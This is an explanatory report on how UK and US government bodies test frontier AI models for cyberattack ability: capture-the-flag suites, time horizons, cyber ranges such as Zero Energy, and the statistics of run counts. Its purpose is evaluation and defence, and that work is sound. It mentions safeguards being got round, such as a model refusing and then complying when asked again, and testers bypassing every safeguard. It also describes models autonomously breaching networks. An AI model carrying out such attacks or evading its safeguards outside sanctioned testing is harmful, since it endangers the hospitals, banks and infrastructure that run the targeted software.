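# Government testing and vetted access for AI models that can carry out cyberattacks

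## What cyber-capable models are and which government bodies deal with them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A cyber-capable model can do substantial parts of a cyberattack, or of the matching defensive work, with little human help. By 2026 several frontier models were cyber-capable. The American company Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, later rated its Astra model "Critical" under its own risk framework. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*, a model gets that rating if it can build working attack code for many well-defended systems without help, or can plan and carry out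 a whole attack on a well-defended target from a high-level goal.

Banks, hospitals and power grids run on the same kinds of software, so governments now test these models and take an interest in who may use them.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. Suppose a hospital's booking system displays referral letters using a small free library, written by a volunteer, that opens scanned images. Each image file begins with a number that gives the picture's width. The library reserves memory based on that number, then copies the picture in without checking that it fits. If a file gives its width as 100 but contains rows of 5,000, the copy will overwrite whatever is stored next to the reserved memory. This vulnerability is a zero-day as long as the software's maker doesn't know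 about it and no fix exists.

Such a flaw can go unnoticed for years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, describes a real case in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. The faulty assumption entered the code in 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Automated testing tools had run the flawed line five million times without catching the problem.

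Suppose somebody reads the image library closely and notices the missing check. Knowing only this, they could probably do no more than crash the booking system with an oversized picture. To do worse, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability. In this case, the exploit would be an image whose extra bytes land in memory so precisely that the computer runs them as instructions, which might copy out the patient records.

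The research group Epoch AI points out in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are separate skills, and that an attacker needs both. Models have acquired the two skills at different rates. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, found vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

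If the person who found the image flaw is friendly, she writes privately to the library's maintainer and attaches a sample file that triggers the crash, so that the maintainer can confirm the flaw. The maintainer adds two lines that reject any file whose picture does not match its declared width, and publishes this update, called a patch, as a new version. The flaw also gets its own number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of known vulnerabilities.

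The flaw is no longer a zero-day, but the hospital's own system remains vulnerable until it installs the new version. Anyone can compare the old code with the new, see which check was missing and work out an exploit. Security specialists call a known flaw that is not yet widely patched an N-day. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis of the Mythos release, puts the usual delay between a patch's release and its installation at weeks to months.

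### Why the ability is dual-use

Defenders and attackers do the same work until they find a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues, for example, gave Mythos Preview a program and its source code in a sealed environment with no internet connection. Their prompt amounted to a one-sentence request to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a fault might be, ran the program to check, and repeated this as needed. It finished by either stating that it had found nothing or writing a bug report with a demonstration exploit and steps to reproduce the bug. The same report could help a maintainer write a patch or a criminal break in.

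Defenders need exploits too, so a developer who lets a model find flaws but stops it from exploiting them also makes it less useful for defense. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, and Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at building exploits. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two of the companies with early access, also reported that the model could chain several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix.

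Whether these models will help attackers or defenders more is disputed. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, after a transition that may be tumultuous. They compare the models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input and check for crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers at first but are now a standard part of defence. The comparison is limited because a fuzzer only produces a crash and leaves the exploit to a human expert, whereas these models can write the exploit as well. This difference matters because the work required to exploit vulnerabilities has limited attackers. According to Just Security, they have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities.

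British officials describe the danger in similar terms. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), by the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defence, says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November 2026 that the risk comes from old vulnerabilities, tolerated for too long, which people can now discover and exploit at scale. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported the speech and added that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws.

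### Why developers cannot simply leave it out

Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview's hacking skills emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for them. This is plausible because a programmer debugging unfamiliar software reads it, guesses what is wrong, runs it, adds diagnostic output and tries again, and searching for vulnerabilities involves much the same steps. Autonomy matters because the search is long and most guesses fail, so a model that loses track of its work after ten minutes will rarely succeed.

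Outsiders cannot check what went into Anthropic's training, but government testing is consistent with the idea that hacking skill comes with general skill. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British body that tests frontier models, tracked both software and cyber abilities. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5 percent of software tasks that would take a person an hour; by mid-2025 they completed over 40 percent. The length of cyber task that models could finish unaided rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. These parallel gains do not prove a common cause, and AISI's figures stop well before the models of 2026.

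A developer might try to keep hacking material out of the training data. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective and selective safeguard, though further training might undo it. Filtering is harder for code, because text that teaches a model to repair a missing length check also teaches it to recognise one, and a model without that knowledge would be a worse programmer.

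Developers therefore mostly leave the ability in the model and add safeguards: they train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter out dangerous output, monitor use, and check who holds each account. Most of these safeguards work only if the developer controls the computer running the model.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on servers operated by its developer or a cloud company. Users send requests and receive answers, but never possess the model. The operator can require proof of identity before opening an account, scan requests and answers, give customers different levels of freedom, and close accounts that look suspicious. It can also withdraw the model from everyone at once.

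An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's behaviour. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model in private, without the filters and account checks on the developer's servers, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but this may not hold for long. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused to take software apart for analysis, but complied when asked again.

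Hosting a model gives its developer considerable but incomplete control. According to Just Security, at least one group obtained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. AISI has also found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested. The operator of a hosted model can still respond to such problems, for instance by closing a leaked account or improving a weak filter. AISI regards the period when only hosted models have a given ability as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest systems before comparable ones become freely available.

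The control that lets an operator cut off a criminal also puts honest users at risk, because the operator can also cut off a hospital or a whole country, possibly on the orders of its own government.

### The government bodies and their jobs

Two bodies do most of the published government testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates frontier models for capabilities including cyber, chemical and biological ones, and tests how well safeguards hold. By late 2025 it had studied more than 30 systems. It is a research organisation and has no power to license models or forbid their release. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page lists it as part of the Cabinet Office. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST (2025) describes CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing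 commercial AI systems. The two bodies sometimes work together, and in July 2026 they jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3.

Both bodies began in 2023, as the UK AI Safety Institute and the US AI Safety Institute, and changed their names in 2025. Kyle (2025), then the British minister responsible, linked the new British name to serious risks with security implications, including cyberattacks, in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The American change came in June, when the U.S. Department of Commerce described the renamed centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

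The National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, handles the classified side of the American work. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a secret benchmarking process and has the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The order does not name CAISI, and it mentions NIST's director only as someone through whom the Commerce Department gives advice. A developer in the United States may therefore deal with both a civilian tester that publishes some of its findings and an intelligence agency whose test and threshold are secret.

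The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks, for which it can issue binding directives, and advises the operators of critical infrastructure. Under the same order, it is also supposed to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

In Britain, the NCSC works on cyber defence. It publishes guidance, helps organisations that have suffered an attack, and assesses threats by combining classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources, as it explains in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. It also supports AISI's testing of models. AISI consulted it when building its newest cyber ranges, the simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra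 solve Zero Energy* (2026).

The European Union has a cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which provides expertise to member states and EU institutions and helps them coordinate. Each member state keeps its own authorities for defence and incident response.

### The events of 2026 and the tasks they set

- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and, through Project Glasswing, limits it to selected organisations for defensive work.
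- **2 June:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register prints three days later.
- **July:** AISI and CAISI find that Kimi K3 trails the leading closed American models in cyber capability, as AISI reports.
- **6 October:** Anthropic opens an expanded programme with three levels of access for security professionals.
- **3 November:** The NCSC's chief executive warns of a possible unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months, as Martin reports.
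- **1 December:** AISI reports that two OpenAI models, tested with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run.

A government that wants to manage such models has to test them, preferably before general release, and know how far it can trust the results. Somebody must then decide whether to release a model, and in what form. If the release is restricted, somebody must also decide who gets access and on what terms, and monitor how those users use the model. The flaws that the models find are of little use to defenders until maintainers have written patches and organisations have installed them, so repair needs its own staff and funding. A country that relies on a foreign developer's hosted model has to plan for the possibility that the developer or its government will cut off access.

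## How to measure what a model can do in a cyberattack

Testers measure a model's hacking ability in four main ways. They give it short exercises with known answers, and they can convert its scores into a time horizon, the length of task the model can finish. They also have it carry out whole attacks in cyber ranges. In the most realistic tests, it searches for unknown flaws in software that people use. More realistic tests take longer to build, so testers have fewer of them. In the spring of 2026, AISI had 95 short exercises but only two cyber ranges.

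### Capture-the-flag tasks

A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking exercise that a player solves by retrieving a hidden piece of text, the flag. A tester might build a small web shop with a faulty login form and put the flag in a file that only the shop's administrator can open. The model gets the shop's address, a command line with ordinary hacking tools, and an instruction to find the flag. It succeeds if it submits the right text. Since a program can check the answer, the tester can run hundreds of attempts without judging any by hand.

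AISI sorts its 95 tasks into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. The security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular helped build the advanced tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Some of these require the model to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, or to write an exploit for a memory flaw. Others involve breaking encryption, or unpacking malicious software whose author has disguised the code. Each model gets about five attempts at an advanced task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so this limit restricts how long it can work on a problem.

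No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at such tasks. In a later AISI comparison, it scored 68.6 percent, against 71.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

GPT-5.5's 2.8-point lead over Mythos Preview is too small to rank the two models. Each of their scores has an error margin of eight to nine points, and Mythos Preview's two results differ from each other by more than 2.8 points. All four scores are multiples of 1/105, which suggests 21 expert tasks with five attempts each. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 of 105 attempts and Mythos Preview in 72. Repeated attempts at one task also provide less information than attempts at different tasks, because a model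 that solves a task once will often solve it again. The 19-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 is better evidence of a real difference.

A test suite stops being informative once models solve nearly everything in it. GPT-5.5 reached 99 percent on AISI's practitioner tasks, and every current frontier model has solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also concludes that capture-the-flag tests may be approaching saturation.

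Irregular had the same problem with its Atomic Challenges, a suite of 22 narrow tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model scored 100 percent in two of the three domains, simulated network attacks and vulnerability research, where the older GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94 and 85 percent. Only the third domain, evasion, still had room for improvement, and there the models were level at 52 and 51 percent. An average over the whole suite would hide the lack of improvement in evasion.

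Even a perfect score on an exercise measures only part of what an attack requires. The player knows that the target contains a flaw and that the exercise can be solved. An intruder in a company's network has to decide which of many machines to investigate, and may spend most of the effort on machines that turn out to be useless.

### Time horizons

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the tasks. A score of 70 percent on "expert tasks" could mean that the model is impressive or that the tasks are easy. A time horizon expresses the result in a more familiar unit, time. It is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes at a set success rate.

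To calculate one, testers first find out or estimate how long an expert takes on each task. They then run the model on all the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures, with success becoming less likely as tasks get longer. A common choice is the logistic curve

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply its success falls. Suppose h is two hours and b is 1. The model then has a 50 percent horizon of two hours, but its 80 percent horizon is only 30 minutes, since p reaches 0.8 when t is a quarter of h. Two studies can therefore report very different horizons for the same model just by choosing different success rates.

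AISI mostly uses the 80 percent threshold. For instance, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which lowers the scores but keeps them comparable between models.

Governments care about how fast models are improving as well as what the models can do now, because the pace affects how much time there is to prepare. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The first rate implies almost threefold growth in a year and the second almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either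 trend predicted, but AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend.

The 4.7-month figure does not depend heavily on any one model. AISI recalculated it with each model left out in turn and got values between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other groups have found similar rates with different tasks:

- Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, describes an estimate from June 2025 that used five existing benchmarks and gave a doubling time of roughly five months.
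- Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, as The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports. Counting from 2019, the same study gives 9.8 months.
- The research non-profit METR measures software engineering, a broader but related skill. AISI calculates from its results that the horizon there has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

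These studies agree much more closely on the speed of progress than on what models can do at a given time. In June 2025, Peters estimated the 50 percent horizon of the best models at six minutes, while AISI's trends report put it at an hour or more for the same period. Peters gave the models only one attempt at each task, and the two studies used different tasks. A horizon is therefore most useful for comparing models that one group has tested in the same setup.

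By the spring of 2026 AISI was also running out of long tasks. Its longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Because the models don't regularly fail any of the tasks, AISI can't tell from the fitted curve where success drops off, and its estimates for these two models have very wide upper error bars. Longer tasks would fix this, but experts would need to spend days on each one for AISI to time it properly. AISI has only a few human timings even for the current six.

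A time horizon of eight hours does not mean that a model can do everything a security specialist does in a working day. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly but have little trouble with others that people find hard. AISI's tasks cover only some of the skills an attacker uses, and each has a clear goal and a self-contained setting.

### Cyber ranges

In a cyber range, the model has to link many such skills. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and has to copy sensitive data out of a protected database. It must map the network, exploit vulnerable machines, steal passwords and use them to reach further machines, and at one stage take a program apart to see how it works.

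*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study that reuses AISI's data, describes the test setup. The model repeatedly reasons about what to do, issues a command and reads the result. It has the attack tools in Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers, and some others. When the record of its work gets too long, software condenses it so that the model can continue. The range has 32 steps, which the study groups into nine milestones for scoring.

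Testers can count how often a model reaches the database or how many steps it completes on average. The average is useful when no model finishes. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

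Step counts can make a model look closer to success than it is, because some steps are harder than others. The best run in that paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 percent. By the paper's estimate, a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack, and the completed steps account for only about six of those hours, or 43 percent. AISI has since put the human time for the whole attack at 20 hours.

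In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. With a budget of 100 million tokens, it succeeded in three of ten runs and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 then completed the attack in two of ten runs with the same budget, as The Decoder reports.

AISI published higher figures in May. Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 finished three of ten, again with up to 100 million tokens. The new Mythos result came from a later checkpoint, a version of the same model saved after further development. The name "Mythos Preview" covers both checkpoints, so anyone quoting a result needs to specify which one was tested. AISI does not explain the change for GPT-5.5.

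AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs a plant's machinery. The best models in the range paper averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none got past the third. The first Mythos checkpoint and GPT-5.5 also failed, but they got stuck on the ordinary office computers that an attacker has to get through first, so their failure shows little about their skill with industrial equipment. The later Mythos checkpoint solved the range in three of ten runs.

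Irregular has a comparable test with ten long scenarios. Its designers use attack trees, diagrams that show what an attacker must achieve before each step becomes possible. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that models often do well at code generation or network analysis in isolation but fail when they have to combine such tasks in sequence or recover from their own mistakes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59 percent of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 27 percent. The two models were much closer on Irregular's narrow tasks, where both were already near the top in two domains.

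The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are easier than many real networks. Their builders planted weaknesses that form a route to the goal, nobody defends the machines, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

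RAND's researchers also call for ranges with active defenders. They saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had already done to a target. RAND considers this a danger to organisations that clean up only partly after a break-in. It also means testers have to reset a range completely between runs, or the second model may get credit for the first one's work.

### The Zero Energy test

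AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy. It represents the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps worked on the range with AISI and that the NCSC reviewed its design. The builders followed many standard defensive practices. They worked out in advance how an attacker might proceed and had experts review the design's security.

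Most importantly, the builders of Zero Energy planted no route for the model to find, and nobody could be sure beforehand that one existed. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the network was secure or the models were weak attackers. On The Last Ones, by contrast, a model that fails has missed a route that the builders know exists.

AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. A pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested from 10 to 13 November 2026, solved the range in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost an estimated $168 in model use, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated infrastructure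 fault cut short its twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes as the control model, failed in every run.

The successful runs prove that the network could be breached, so the task was possible even though Sol failed at it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

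Both Astra models always succeeded, so their success rates cannot show which is better. The medians suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast and cost about 60 percent less, but medians alone do not show how much the two models' times and costs overlapped across runs.

Both models got in by doing what AISI called "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. A model that only applied known techniques would do well against old, unpatched systems but could get stuck on a network whose owners had fixed the known weaknesses.

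Some press coverage contrasted the model's five hours with people's five months of work. Thesis9 points out that the people spent those months building the network, while the model was breaking into it. A fair comparison would require knowing how long skilled human attackers take to break into Zero Energy.

Zero Energy has automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test does not show whether the models could stay hidden or keep their access once somebody responded. It is also smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems, real users or internet connection. An attacker therefore has less to search but also fewer ways in. It cannot, for example, trick an employee into giving up a password, as real intruders often can. AISI considers the range significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot say by how much.

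### Searches for flaws in real software

Testers can use existing products as targets instead of building their own. In Irregular's FrontierCyber, the model attacks current software and hardware that anyone can buy or download. Irregular sets a verifiable goal, such as running a command on a database server, but doesn't plant a flaw or tell the model how to reach the goal. Depending on the challenge, the model may need to find a new vulnerability or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration.

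GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges into four tiers by predicted difficulty.

| Tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The tiers did not predict these models' success rates very well. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. A claim that a model "solves 39 percent of hard challenges" is therefore of little use in predicting how it would fare against a particular product. The Elite tier is the exception, as neither model solved any of its challenges. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

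This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that the same model broke into a hardened network every time. A likely explanation is that "hardened" means different things in the two tests. Zero Energy consists of many parts that a small team configured in five months, and an attacker may need only a few mistakes among them. The toughest commercial products have been attacked and repaired for years. Anyone judging such a result should ask exactly what the model was attacking.

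The most direct evidence from FrontierCyber is the list of zero-days, which Irregular is disclosing to the makers of the affected products. GPT-6 Astra found a memory flaw in a widely used open-source database system and wrote an exploit that let it run commands with the database server's privileges. The exploit worked on several release lines, including the latest version at the time. The model also found that an app with permission to read text messages on an up-to-date mobile device could change or delete them.

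The model also found a flaw in the part of a common browser that runs the code in web pages, and used the flaw to run its own code. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps such code away from the rest of the computer. An attacker would need a second flaw to get through that barrier on an ordinary installation. Irregular correctly counts the discovery as a zero-day, but saying that the model "hacked a browser" would exaggerate it.

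When a test on real software turns up nothing, the tester cannot know whether the model missed a flaw or there was none within reach, a problem that exercises do not have. The success rate therefore depends on the quality of the products as well as on the model, and it will change as the makers fix their products. Irregular handled this by running both models on the same snapshot of the benchmark, so the comparison is fair even though the absolute rates are hard to interpret.

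AISI has tried a similar search from the defender's side. For two weeks, its staff used several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform, used to test changes before they go live. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The exercise gave no success rate, because nobody knows how many mistakes the platform contained, but it showed that models can find problems that a technically skilled organisation had missed in its own systems.

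### What ten or twelve runs can show

AISI's range results come from about ten runs per model, so chance affects them a lot. If a model finishes The Last Ones in three runs out of ten, the best estimate of its chance of finishing any given run is 30 percent, but a model with a true rate of 20 or 50 percent could easily have produced the same result.

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval:

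(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the interval is centered at 0.356 and extends 0.248 to either side. The true rate could therefore lie between about 11 and 60 percent.

If a model succeeds in all 12 of its runs, the simpler formula found in many textbooks gives a success rate of 100 percent with no uncertainty, which cannot be right after so few runs. The lower end of the 95 percent Wilson interval is n/(n + z²), or 12/15.84, which is about 76 percent. A model that fails one time in five would have about a 7 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

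| Range | Model | Runs solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first figure | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May figure | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
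| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

Two or three successes each are too few to rank GPT-5.5 against the first Mythos checkpoint. Even the apparent doubling between the two Mythos checkpoints, from three successes out of ten to six, is weak evidence of improvement. By Fisher's exact test, if the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would divide the successes at least this unevenly about 37 percent of the time. The later checkpoint may well be better, and its success on Cooling Tower points the same way, but these completion counts do not establish it.

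The results are strong evidence that the later checkpoint was more capable than Opus 4.6. If the two were equally able, a split of six successes to none would occur only about 1 percent of the time. For the first checkpoint's three successes to none, the figure is 21 percent. Those three successes prove that the first checkpoint could finish the range, since one success would be enough, but they don't show how much more reliable it was than Opus 4.6.

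GPT-6.2 Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy is also unlikely to be due to chance. AISI's published results omit the number of runs Sol had, but even if it had only three and failed them all, chance would produce such a split against Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs only once in 455 cases. The FrontierCyber result also holds up because it is based on more challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226, which gives an interval of 32 to 45 percent, far above Sol's 11 to 20 percent.

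Detecting smaller differences takes many more runs. A tester would need about 42 runs of each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a 30 percent success rate and a 60 percent one. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 42 runs would cost roughly $7,000 in model use, which is little compared with the cost of five months of building.

However, extra runs only reduce the uncertainty about one network. The interval of 76 to 100 percent describes how often GPT-6.2 Astra would break into Zero Energy if AISI repeated the test under the same conditions. To estimate the share of company networks that the model could break into, AISI would have to test it on many networks built by different people.

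## How to tell whether a test result can be trusted

Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance, but not the effect of an unrealistic condition that every run shares. If nobody defends the simulated network used in a test, a hundred runs will overstate a model's chances against a defended network just as much as ten would. Anyone who relies on a published score therefore needs to know the test conditions and whether each one raised or lowered the score.

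A success is also better evidence than a failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a model's successes set a lower bound on its capability. A failure might only mean that the prompt was poor or the budget too small.

### Safeguards and compute

Capability testers usually turn off the developer's safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack a server gets the same zero as one that doesn't know how. The score then measures what the model itself can do, and ordinary customers should expect less from the public product. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the paper on the Zero Energy range, includes this warning.

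Testers also limit how many tokens a model may use, since tokens cost money. AISI found that raising these limits changes a model's measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast frontier models appear to improve. On The Last Ones, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. Mythos Preview completed 22 with 100 million. Someone who compared 22 with 9.8 would overestimate the newer model's improvement, because about half of the 12-step difference comes from the larger budget.

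A low token limit can also hide improvements between models. If an old model gets stuck after 10 million tokens while a new one keeps making progress up to 100 million, the two may look equally good in a test limited to 10 million.

The best way to check whether a token limit is holding down a model's score is to compare its scores at several limits. If a model solves 20 percent of tasks with 10 million tokens, 35 percent with 30 million and 50 percent with 100 million, its score is still rising at the highest limit, so 50 percent is a lower bound on what the model can do. If the scores are 48, 50 and 50 percent, more tokens alone will probably not help much, though better tools still might.

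Attackers can choose their own budgets. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million. At that price, the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows in its time-horizon tests would cost less than $6. Such a limit is useful for comparing models, but a criminal who expects a large ransom would be unlikely to spend so little.

### Defenders, planted flaws and starting position

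A test without defenders gives a higher score than the model would get against a network with a competent security team, but it's hard to estimate how much higher. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that the success rate of AI attackers fell to between 0 and 55 percent, depending on the configuration, when an automated defender changed the network's rules during the attack. The company is promoting its own defensive tools, so these figures are better evidence that active defence helps than of how much. A reader should also check whether anyone responded to alarms in the test, since an alarm alone won't stop an attack.

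Planting a flaw in the test network usually raises a model's score because it guarantees a way in. Without a planted flaw, the score depends partly on how well the builders secured the network.

A test that starts the model inside the network doesn't measure whether it can break in. Suppose a model can break in from the internet one time in five and, once inside, can take over the network nine times in ten. The test would show a 90 percent success rate, but the whole attack would succeed only 18 percent of the time. The 90 percent figure is still useful to a company worried about dishonest employees or attackers with stolen passwords, who may already have access.

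### Saturated and familiar tests

A score near 100 percent suggests that the test is saturated. Constantin reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (July 2026) that models were learning to hack faster than anyone could build tests for them.

A model may also get a perfect score partly because it remembers answers from its training data. Researchers often publish explanations of known flaws, sometimes with working exploits, and this material can end up in the training data, a problem evaluators call contamination. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on the ExploitBench test but 39 percent on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the technology vendor noze. The newer flaws might have been harder, so the 61-point gap can't be attributed to contamination alone. Still, the lower score is a better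 guide to how the model would handle newly discovered flaws.

### The checks applied to Zero Energy

| Check | Zero Energy | Effect on the Astra models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Off | Higher than the public product would get |
| Compute | Enough for every completed run to succeed | None, though a larger budget might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Defenders | Automated protection, but no people or AI responding | Higher than against a team that responds |
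| Planted route | None | Probably lower than with a planted route |
| Starting position | Better than AISI intended | Higher than for an attacker outside the network |
| Saturation | Both models at 100 percent | Any difference in success rate stays hidden |

The models' starting position needs the most careful checking. AISI intended the models to start with a network connection but no account on the company's systems, and to break into the outward-facing machines first. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that a mistake in the router's configuration let the models skip that stage and reach protected internal services directly. The 23 successful runs are therefore not evidence of 23 complete break-ins from outside.

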